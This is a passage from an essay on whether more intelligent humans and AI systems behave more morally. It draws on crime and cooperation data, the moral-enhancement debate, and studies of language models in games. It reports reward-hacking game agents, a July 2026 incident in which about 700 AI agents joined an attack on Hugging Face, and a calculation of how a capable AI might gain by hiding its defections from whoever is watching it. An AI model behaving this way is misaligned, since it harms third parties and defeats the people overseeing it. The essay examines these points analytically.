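Individual cases don't show whether intelligent people defend their views more skilfully. The Main Office's leaders justified atrocity on moral grounds, and ethicists who condemn eating meat but eat it anyway may have clever excuses. But less intelligent people also justify themselves, and nobody has shown that their excuses are easier to overcome.

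Bias about values is also harder to recognise than bias about facts. The table experiment had a correct answer, because 84% is more than 75%. But if someone rejects an argument for open borders, we can't tell from that alone whether they reasoned badly or hold different principles. Researchers could give people equally strong arguments for and against their values and record whether the more intelligent are more reluctant to change their minds in one direction than in the other, but they would first have to agree on which moral arguments are equally strong.

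If intelligence does entrench moral values, the result would depend on the values. The same skill would help a fanatic answer objections to persecution and a decent person find the flaws in propaganda for it.

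## What could explain the pattern across the evidence

People with higher test scores do better on some measures of morality and about the same as others on the rest. The last column shows whether the relation remains when researchers compare siblings or twins. A dash means the main studies did not include this comparison.

| Evidence | Relation with intelligence | Within families |
|---|---|---|
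| Cooperation in repeated games | Much higher in high-scoring groups when cooperating paid well, little different when it paid less | – |
| One-shot games | Mixed | – |
| Giving to charity | r of about 0.19 | Remains, at about 0.12 |
| Voting | r of about 0.26 | Remains, at about 0.10 |
| Violent convictions | Convicted men averaged about 10 IQ points lower | Remains, at roughly two thirds of its expected strength |
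| Moral reasoning tests | 0.24 | – |
| Stated concern for others | Weakly positive in Australia, about −0.19 in Britain | – |
| Trust in strangers (standard question) | 0.12 to 0.21 SD higher per SD | – |
| Prejudice | −0.19, but about zero averaged over 24 varied groups | – |
| Dark Triad traits | Between −0.08 and 0.02 | – |
| Bias towards one's own side | Near zero | – |

Intelligence might make people care more about others, or it might help them see that treating others well pays. Intelligent people might also be quicker to learn the norms around them. Or genes, health and upbringing might influence both intelligence and conduct. These explanations predict different things:

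| Main cause | Cooperation when it pays less | Generosity when nothing comes back | Callous traits | Between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Higher | Higher | Clearly lower | Remains |
| Seeing that good conduct pays | No higher | No higher, perhaps lower | Unrelated | Remains |
| Learning norms | Depends on the norm | Higher where others approve | Unrelated | Remains |
| Shared causes | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Shrinks or disappears |
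| **Observed** | No higher | Higher for donations, mixed in games | Nearly unrelated | Shrinks but remains |

No single explanation matches all the observations, so more than one is probably at work.

### Concern for others

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that reasoning leads people to care about a wider range of others. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "It's good for me" won't persuade anyone else, so a justification has to give the speaker's interests no more weight than the similar interests of others. At first this applies only within the tribe. But once people accept that their own interests aren't special, they can ask why their tribe's interests should be. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who starts can't easily stop partway.

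One of his examples is inheritance law. When a German who owned property in France died, the French state used to confiscate it. The revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code then limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same treatment, and France dropped that condition in 1819.

Singer also has to answer rival principles, such as the view that everyone should pursue their own interests whatever the consequences. If this view is only a preference, he replies, it should count as one preference among many. If it is meant to be true regardless of anyone's interests, its defenders need to explain how such a truth could exist and why it would give anyone a reason to act.

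Even if this reply succeeds, a psychopath could follow every step of the argument and still put himself first.

Singer's examples also concern whole societies over long periods. He quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who observed that people can't manage their rationalisations alone because others keep challenging them. If moral progress happens through public discussion, people who could not have invented an argument can still learn from it. Singer could therefore be right about history even if more intelligent people are no kinder than others.

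Most of the evidence on individuals counts against the idea that intelligence increases concern for others. Higher scorers at Warwick did not cooperate more from the first round, and callous traits are not clearly rarer among intelligent people, though greater concern should have produced both results. Participants of higher ability also judged a dangerous foreign car more harshly than a domestic one, just as others did, although greater impartiality should have weakened this double standard.

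Experiments on generosity have produced inconsistent results. Elinder and Erixson list nine studies that used games such as the dictator game. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no relation. The best evidence that more intelligent people have greater moral concern comes from studies in which they donated more, reported die rolls more honestly, or returned more money to generous partners in a one-shot trust game. It is plausible that intelligence has a small effect on moral concern, but a large one should have shown up in the personality questionnaires.

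### Good conduct that pays

The idea that intelligence helps people see what is in their interest fits the cooperation experiments well. It also fits the findings on theft, since someone with better career prospects has more to lose from a criminal record.

This explanation is harder to apply to donations. Elinder and Erixson mention that able people might give more because they can earn the money back more easily, because a gift advertises their ability, or because they better understand that others will return favours. But income barely affected the comparison between twins, and a gift that nobody hears about can't impress anyone or earn a favour.

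Voting is also hard to explain by self-interest. One vote almost never decides an election, so purely self-interested people would stay at home, and intelligent people should be the first to realise this. Yet voting was more closely related to intelligence than giving was, at least before the researchers compared twins.

### Learning approved norms

Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Are More Prosocial* lists faster learning of moral norms as one possible reason for the Swedish results. Swedes generally approve of voting and giving to charity, so people who learn norms quickly might do more of both, even without a reward.

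This would also explain why more intelligent people in Minnesota held less conventional values mainly if they had been to college, and why more intelligent white Americans expressed less racial prejudice only in later generations.

Norm learning doesn't explain violence well. Almost everyone knows by age 18 that they shouldn't beat people up, so men with low scores can't be more violent simply because they haven't learned the rule.

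Intelligent Australians said they valued conformity less, but people can pick up a group's views without valuing conformity, especially if one of those views is that everyone should think for themselves.

### Shared causes

Elinder and Erixson mention that lead, air pollution and a mother's drinking during pregnancy can harm a child's cognitive development. If these exposures also make a child more impulsive, they could produce part of the relation between intelligence and conduct. Comparing twins with each other removes much of this influence, which may be one reason intelligence was less strongly related to giving and voting in those comparisons.

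The evidence for family income as a shared cause is weak. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* compared siblings in a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people and found no causal link between childhood family income and arrests for violent crime. A sibling comparison can't show whether the remaining family influence comes from genes or upbringing. According to the same paper, other studies have typically found that siblings' shared environment contributes only modestly to violent convictions, which suggests that genes are the more important shared cause.

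Researchers can also follow the same people over time. Elinder and Erixson cite a study by James (2011) in which elderly Americans gave less to charity as their cognitive abilities declined. Their genes and childhoods didn't change, so those can't explain the drop in giving. But an illness could both impair someone's thinking and make it harder to arrange a donation, however much they care about the cause.

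Shared causes probably explain part of the relation between intelligence and giving, voting and crime, but they don't easily explain the results of the cooperation experiments. If the same genes made people both clever and kind, the more intelligent participants at Warwick should have cooperated more even when cooperation paid less.

### Patience and self-control

Many kinds of good conduct require giving up something now for a larger benefit later. Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They often describe the choices with the formula

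V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is what a person would accept today instead of an amount A after D days. A higher k means that the person discounts the future more. With k = 0.01 per day, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50 dollars today. With k = 0.002, it is worth 100/(1 + 0.2) = 83 dollars.

More intelligent people tend to discount delayed rewards less. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes a meta-analysis by Shamosh and Gray that pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. The correlation was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving the money. Walter Mischel, who devised the marshmallow test of self-control in children, had earlier found a correlation of 0.29 between intelligence and willingness to wait for better sweets.

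The relation also exists among older people. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* found that those with lower cognitive ability discounted future rewards more, even after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and chronic illness. The relation remained when the researchers excluded the few participants with very low scores on a dementia screening test.

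However, these choices are partly arithmetic problems. Waiting a month to receive 110 dollars instead of 100 earns 10% a month, which compounds to 214% a year. Someone who notices this might wait because no bank offers a similar return, and someone who doesn't notice might look impatient. A person with an unpaid electricity bill may also have a good reason to take the 100 dollars now.

Patience in this sense can't explain much of the cooperation at Warwick, where the next round came within seconds. With a 75% chance of another round and a partner who would retaliate permanently, cooperation was worthwhile for anyone who gave each later round at least 11% (0.08/0.75) of the weight of the round before it. Few people are too impatient to meet that threshold, so the lower scorers more likely failed to foresee the retaliation or to keep it in mind when they chose.

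Self-control, which includes keeping a goal in mind and resisting a tempting response, is different from valuing the future. A person can want to stay out of prison and still throw a punch. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* describes mixed evidence on whether people with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, discount the future less. So self-control and valuing the future may not be closely related.

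Patience could matter more for crime, where punishment may come months later. But if discounting correlated at 0.3 with offending, it would account for only 0.23 × 0.3 = 0.07 of the usual 0.20 correlation between intelligence and offending, or about a third. Some of the rest could come from self-control that the money questions don't measure.

Neither patience nor self-control is good in itself. Kaczynski needed plenty of both to build and send bombs for 17 years.

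### How often and how badly people do harm

Most of the evidence on crime shows how many people offend, not how much damage they cause. Expected harm depends on both:

expected harm = probability of doing serious harm × damage when it happens.

Suppose that 2% of people at one level of ability do serious harm, each causing an average of $100,000 in damage. The expected harm is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 per person. If a higher level of ability halves the probability and triples the damage, the expected harm is 0.01 × $300,000 = $3,000 per person. Expected harm is then 50% higher, but a count of convictions would show only the drop in offending.

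These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much the damage increases with ability. It probably increases very little for a fight outside a bar. The increase could be large for fraud or weapons, because more able people have access to more money and can build more dangerous things. To attack the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, Aum Shinrikyo needed members who knew some chemistry.

### Improving intelligence or improving morals

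Philosophers have debated a similar problem about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other methods to make people more intelligent. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu warned that such enhancement would speed up science and so give a small immoral minority better means of killing millions. They called for moral enhancement as well, including biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

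Part of Persson and Savulescu's (2011) argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. They note that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Preserving a life also requires keeping countless conditions in place, and removing any one of them ends it.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, considers this claim false. He cites Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. He also points out that vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu reply that rescues like Schuringa's are very rare, and that the eradication campaign took ten years, whereas someone could restart the epidemic much faster by releasing the virus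 at major airports.

The number of people who can cause a catastrophe matters as much as how likely each is to do it. Suppose that a million people have the means, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%.

If enhancement halves each person's chance but gives three million people the means, the risk rises to 78%. Harris mainly replies that enhancement also helps the defenders, for example by letting scientists develop vaccines sooner. If the defenders could stop a third of the attempts, the risk would fall back to 63%. Surveys and crime registers compare people within one society, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if attackers and defenders both became more able.

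Harris also thinks that better reasoning improves morals directly. His example is racism, which usually rests on false beliefs. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with greatly reducing it over the past century, and calls science and education the only proven forms of moral enhancement so far. Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps, but argue that people also need enough motivation to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. They cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that such hostility can return quickly.

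The weak relation between intelligence and callousness supports Persson and Savulescu here. If the correlation of −0.08 between intelligence and psychopathy were causal and psychopathy followed a bell curve, raising someone's IQ by 15 points would reduce their chance of being extremely psychopathic (at least 3 standard deviations above average) by about a quarter. The benefit would disappear if the people who were still that psychopathic each did only about 30% more damage.

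But motivation isn't enough either. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes improving morality from making people more motivated to be moral. A stronger sense of duty, for example, might have made the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office even more determined. But most of these leaders had been to university, which is a problem for Harris. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, agree with him that effective moral enhancement requires moral reasoning.

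The two sides also disagree less about policy than it first seems. Harris reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to pause cognitive enhancement, which would mean losing lives that faster medical progress could save. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that faster science might make moral enhancement possible. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a delay and ask why researchers can't pursue both kinds of enhancement.

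It may be impossible to separate the two kinds of enhancement. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, argue that improving a morally neutral ability such as attention can improve moral behaviour. The slips at Warwick may be an example, because a player who kept the long-term gain in mind would betray a cooperative partner less often, even without caring more about them. But better attention would also help someone who intends harm to carry it out.

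## What the human evidence can imply for artificial minds

More intelligent people behave better in some respects, and the same might be true of more intelligent machines. The cases of educated mass murderers rule out the strongest version of this idea, that enough intelligence makes any mind good, but they do not rule out a more careful version.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds that researchers have studied for long, so they provide the best evidence available on how intelligence relates to moral behavior. More intelligent people tend to be less violent and, under some conditions, more cooperative. The link with violence weakens but remains when researchers compare brothers. Anyone who accepts this evidence but expects no link at all in machines should explain what relevant difference between machines and people would remove it.

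*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice, and so treats intelligence and final goals as independent, has to stop believing that education and knowledge can improve people morally. Giving up that belief would be a serious loss, but the thesis doesn't seem to require it. Teaching a child how farms treat pigs may change what she eats if she already minds when animals suffer. The thesis implies only that the lesson need not work on someone who doesn't mind.

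According to the philosopher Dung in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Aaronson has also pointed out that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. This adds little, because many of those who left Germany were Jewish, and the leading physicists the regime did not persecute were divided.

### Extending a human trend

People differ in intelligence, but their minds are alike in most other respects. They have the same kind of brain, which evolved in ancestors who depended on one another to survive. Nearly all of them grew up with adults who fed them, scolded them and taught them to speak. Crime registers therefore show how conduct varies with intelligence when most other features of the mind stay the same, whereas in a machine those features may all be different from a human's.

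The evidence also covers a narrow range, since about 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130. Extending the curve that Frisell and colleagues fitted to Swedish conscripts up to an IQ of 200 gives a worthless estimate (a risk of violent conviction of roughly 1 in 45,000), because the test could not measure anything near 200 and an IQ only ranks a person among other people. The trend may not hold even at the top of the human range. In Finland, the decline in offending levelled off among the highest scorers.

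Rockets show how such an extrapolation could go wrong. Large rockets like the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones that new companies build, but nobody would conclude that a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V must be safe enough to launch without testing.

Whether the human trend extends to machines depends on what causes it and whether that cause also operates in a machine. If large rockets are safer only because they are expensive and engineers therefore test them more, that trend ends where the testing ends. Something else must explain the human trend, since nobody tests clever people's brains more thoroughly than other people's. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't rescue the hopeful argument, because the other cause may not operate in a machine.

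### Whether a machine would reconsider its goals

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against an argument that starts from human abilities. People can reflect on their goals and drop those that seem unreasonable. According to the argument, a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at intellectual tasks) should be able to do this at least as well, so it should notice that making paperclips is not worth destroying humanity.

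Dung grants that it might have this ability, and so might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. But it would also need a motive for changing its goals. If its only ultimate goal is to produce paperclips, giving up that goal would be a mistake by its own standards, because it would result in fewer paperclips. In his summary of the argument, Dung compares this to a football player who wants his team to win. The player has a reason to keep that goal, because without it he might join the other side.

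However, people do change what they ultimately care about. The college students in Minnesota, for instance, became less conventional during their twenties. One of Dung's two answers is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat for the sake of a cause, and it would be strange to claim that they value the cause only as a means to something like food.

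His other answer is that AI systems are very different from humans, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they aren't in humans. That is more plausible. But if he is right, we can learn little about machines from the human evidence, whether or not it shows that more intelligent people are more moral.

Dung supports this answer by pointing to how developers train many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. This works with almost any rule. Some systems trained to play video games learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game properly. They did this very competently, but getting better at it did not lead them to a more sensible goal. Armstrong, whom Myers and Everett quote, makes a similar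 point by asking how strong a chess program would have to become before it fed hungry people.

Dung leaves open whether developers could produce broad, real-world competence with just any reward function. If a system had to care about people to some degree to understand them well, its abilities would constrain its goals. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects roughly this connection, partly because psychopaths have cognitive deficits. He may mean more specific deficits than a low IQ, but psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence, so people can evidently lack remorse and still reason about as well as anyone else.

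### Which human explanations have a counterpart in machines

Concern for others seems the explanation for the human pattern least likely to carry over to machines. In people, it grows out of emotions such as sympathy and guilt, which evolution and upbringing supply long before they can follow an ethical argument. Reasoning may then widen that concern, as Singer believes, but a machine has no such concern to widen unless its developers have somehow put it there. The human evidence for this explanation is also thin.

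Seeing that good conduct pays requires only goals and foresight, so it should carry over to any system that plans ahead. But good conduct then depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that two players meet repeatedly, with a 75% chance of another round each time. Mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points a round, mutual defection earns 3, and exploiting a cooperator earns 7. Player A cooperates until it notices a defection, then defects for good. It notices each defection with probability q. If player B always defects, its expected total V is

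V = 7 + 0.75 × [q × 12 + (1 − q) × V],

where 12 is what mutual defection is worth from then on (3 / 0.25). If B always cooperates, it expects 5 / 0.25 = 20.

- If A notices half of all defections, V is 18.4, so cooperating pays better.
- If A notices a fifth of them, V is 22, so cheating pays better.

A player gains equally from cooperating and defecting when A notices one in three defections (q = 1/3). A more intelligent player would be better at working this out, but perhaps also better at hiding its defections, which lowers q. A human offender has only one body, which the police can lock up, and often a career to lose. An AI system that runs in many copies might lose less if it were caught.

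Norm learning has the clearest counterpart in AI. A language model learns to predict and produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of praise, blame and advice. Developers then train it towards conduct they approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. A more capable model should pick up these norms faster and apply them better to unfamiliar cases, much as the brightest students in Minnesota changed their values the most at college. This is the best reason to expect part of the human pattern to transfer to AI.

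The outcome still depends on the teachers. Among white Americans born around 1910, more intelligent people did not think better of Black people than less intelligent people did, and a capable model would presumably learn bad norms as efficiently as good ones. Developers can also undo a model's training much more easily than anyone can undo a person's upbringing. Myers and Everett point out that a highly capable model doesn't show the same agreement with human values if it gets no safety training or if someone later trains the safety behaviour away.

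A shared cause could also link capability and good behaviour in AI models. In children, lead can harm intelligence and perhaps self-control. Machines have no close equivalent, but a company with more money and better staff can build a more capable model and also spend more on making it safe. Capability and good behaviour would then go together even if neither affected the other. Myers and Everett attribute the current link largely to deliberate safety work. If they are right, the link would disappear when a company builds a more capable model while cutting back on safety.

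### Language models in cooperation games

Researchers can also test models directly. Many recent language models work through a series of intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them with difficult problems. Comparing these "reasoning models" with models that answer at once is a rough way to see how greater intelligence affects cooperation.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models in games played once. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. The dictator game also uses 100 points. Each model played each game 100 times:

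| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every pair. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of a game in which members could contribute to a common project. Groups of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of o1, which contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions.

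This resembles the finding that intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. However, o1 probably differs from GPT-4o in more than the ability to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because users can switch extended thinking on and off in the same model, and its cooperation barely changed between the two settings.

Li and Shirado also compared results within one model, telling GPT-4o to reason in steps before a one-shot group game. Cooperation fell from 96% without the steps to 33% with 15 of them. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring self-interest, which is close to an instruction not to cooperate.

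These models are now old, and newer ones behave differently. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted counterparts, reasoning models cooperated about as much as earlier models without reasoning, or more. Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-4o in 43% and GPT-5.2 in 54%. The three reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous counterpart and 18% with an exploitative one.

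The newer models also seemed to understand the games better. De Melo and colleagues tried a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older models did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' explanations mentioned matching an uncooperative partner, although the models had nothing to gain by doing so.

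The prisoner's dilemma had a known last round, so cooperating in it could not benefit the models later. With generous counterparts, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the counterpart's reputation. Claude and GPT had cooperated about equally often overall, and both had played the harmony game perfectly. Their difference in the last round therefore seems to come from something other than how well they understood the game, most likely how their developers trained them.

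*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found similar differences among 25 models from seven developers, tested in 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating with other players, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or whether it was a reasoning model.

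In the last of ten rounds, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10–20% for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the largest Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not apply the reasoning that favors defecting in the last round.

In Affonso's results, cooperation appears to rise with capability in some comparisons and fall in others. Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69–72% of the time, compared with 39–40% for its small ones. Newer models are generally more capable, but among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's models, it rose from 8% to 57%.

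Some of the gap between large and small models may be due to their opponents. Most of the large models played only against fixed strategies, whereas the small ones also played against each other. This can't explain the most extreme difference, though. Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round, before it had seen an opponent's move, and GPT-5 Nano almost never did.

A model's cooperation rate also seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but no more than 18.5% of the time in any round of Affonso's cooperation games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it played without explicit reasoning. Affonso found that the same model cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated, and 22% after its partner defected. Because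 the results vary so much, they may be a poor guide to how a model would behave elsewhere.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

More capable models do agree more with people about moral dilemmas. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. He compared their choices with those in the Moral Machine experiment, which had collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the possible victims are young or old, and many or few. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how strongly it influenced a model's choices (m) and people's choices (h). The distance between the model and people is

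D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

The distance D was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer to people (10^−0.10 = 0.79), and halving the distance required a model about 1,000 times as large. Reasoning models were also closer to people. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% in a model with a billion parameters, but only 9% in one with 100 billion.

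The relation with size remained when Takemoto allowed for differences between families of models. But *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models and found that updated versions did not consistently agree with people more than earlier versions did.

Takemoto mostly chose models whose developers had trained them to follow instructions, because models without this training often give unreliable answers. His results therefore can't show whether size alone would bring a model closer to human judgement. A model can also agree with the average person and still be wrong. If most people would rather save an executive than a homeless man, a model gets closer to human judgement by sharing that preference. A model can also predict which pedestrians people would save without caring about any of the pedestrians, so the results are evidence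 of moral competence rather than motivation.

In games and hypothetical dilemmas, models also can't do real damage. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the Nuremberg defendants, these agents are a counterexample to a strong claim, in this case that a highly capable system will see that such an act is wrong and refrain from it. One incident can't show whether more capable agents misbehave more often. We would also need to know how many less capable agents had the same opportunity, and how many of them tried but lacked the skill to succeed.

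### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Myers and Everett found that people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, mainly from Britain. In the four pilot studies, participants read only about AI, for example experts' optimistic or pessimistic predictions about how intelligent it would become. One pilot illustrated an AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which made the AI sound helpful as well as clever, so later studies used neutral descriptions. In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

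In some of the studies, some participants read a description of high intelligence and others read one of low intelligence. In one study, the described level accounted for about 50% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings of moral competence and 16% of that in ratings of moral motivation.

In other studies, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI twice. They first read that his or its intelligence was very low. Then they read that a breakthrough, which was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI, had raised it to a superhuman level. In the study that separated competence from motivation, the average ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

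| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants expected Tom and OmegaAI to gain about the same amount of moral competence, but they expected the AI to gain about twice as much moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect any gain in motivation. The starting point may explain part of the result, because an AI of very low intelligence might not seem able to care about anything.

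In the final study, participants stated directly how much they thought the breakthrough would change each trait. They again expected both moral competence and moral motivation to increase, in Tom and in OmegaAI. Participants who expected a larger increase in motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness. Expected increases in competence had no such association with trustworthiness once Myers and Everett accounted for both competence and motivation.

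The results for danger were inconsistent. Participants in the final study expected OmegaAI to become more dangerous, whereas those in the earlier study rated it slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough. Perhaps people think a more intelligent AI would have better intentions but could also do more harm. All of these ratings are responses to short fictional descriptions, and someone who calls OmegaAI trustworthy in a questionnaire might still hesitate to let a real system manage their savings.

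Myers and Everett suggest that the belief could undermine itself. At present, people who expect a more capable model to agree more with human moral judgements will often be right, but mainly because developers work to make this happen. If voters and politicians believe that intelligence alone is enough to produce this agreement, they may see less reason to demand that work.
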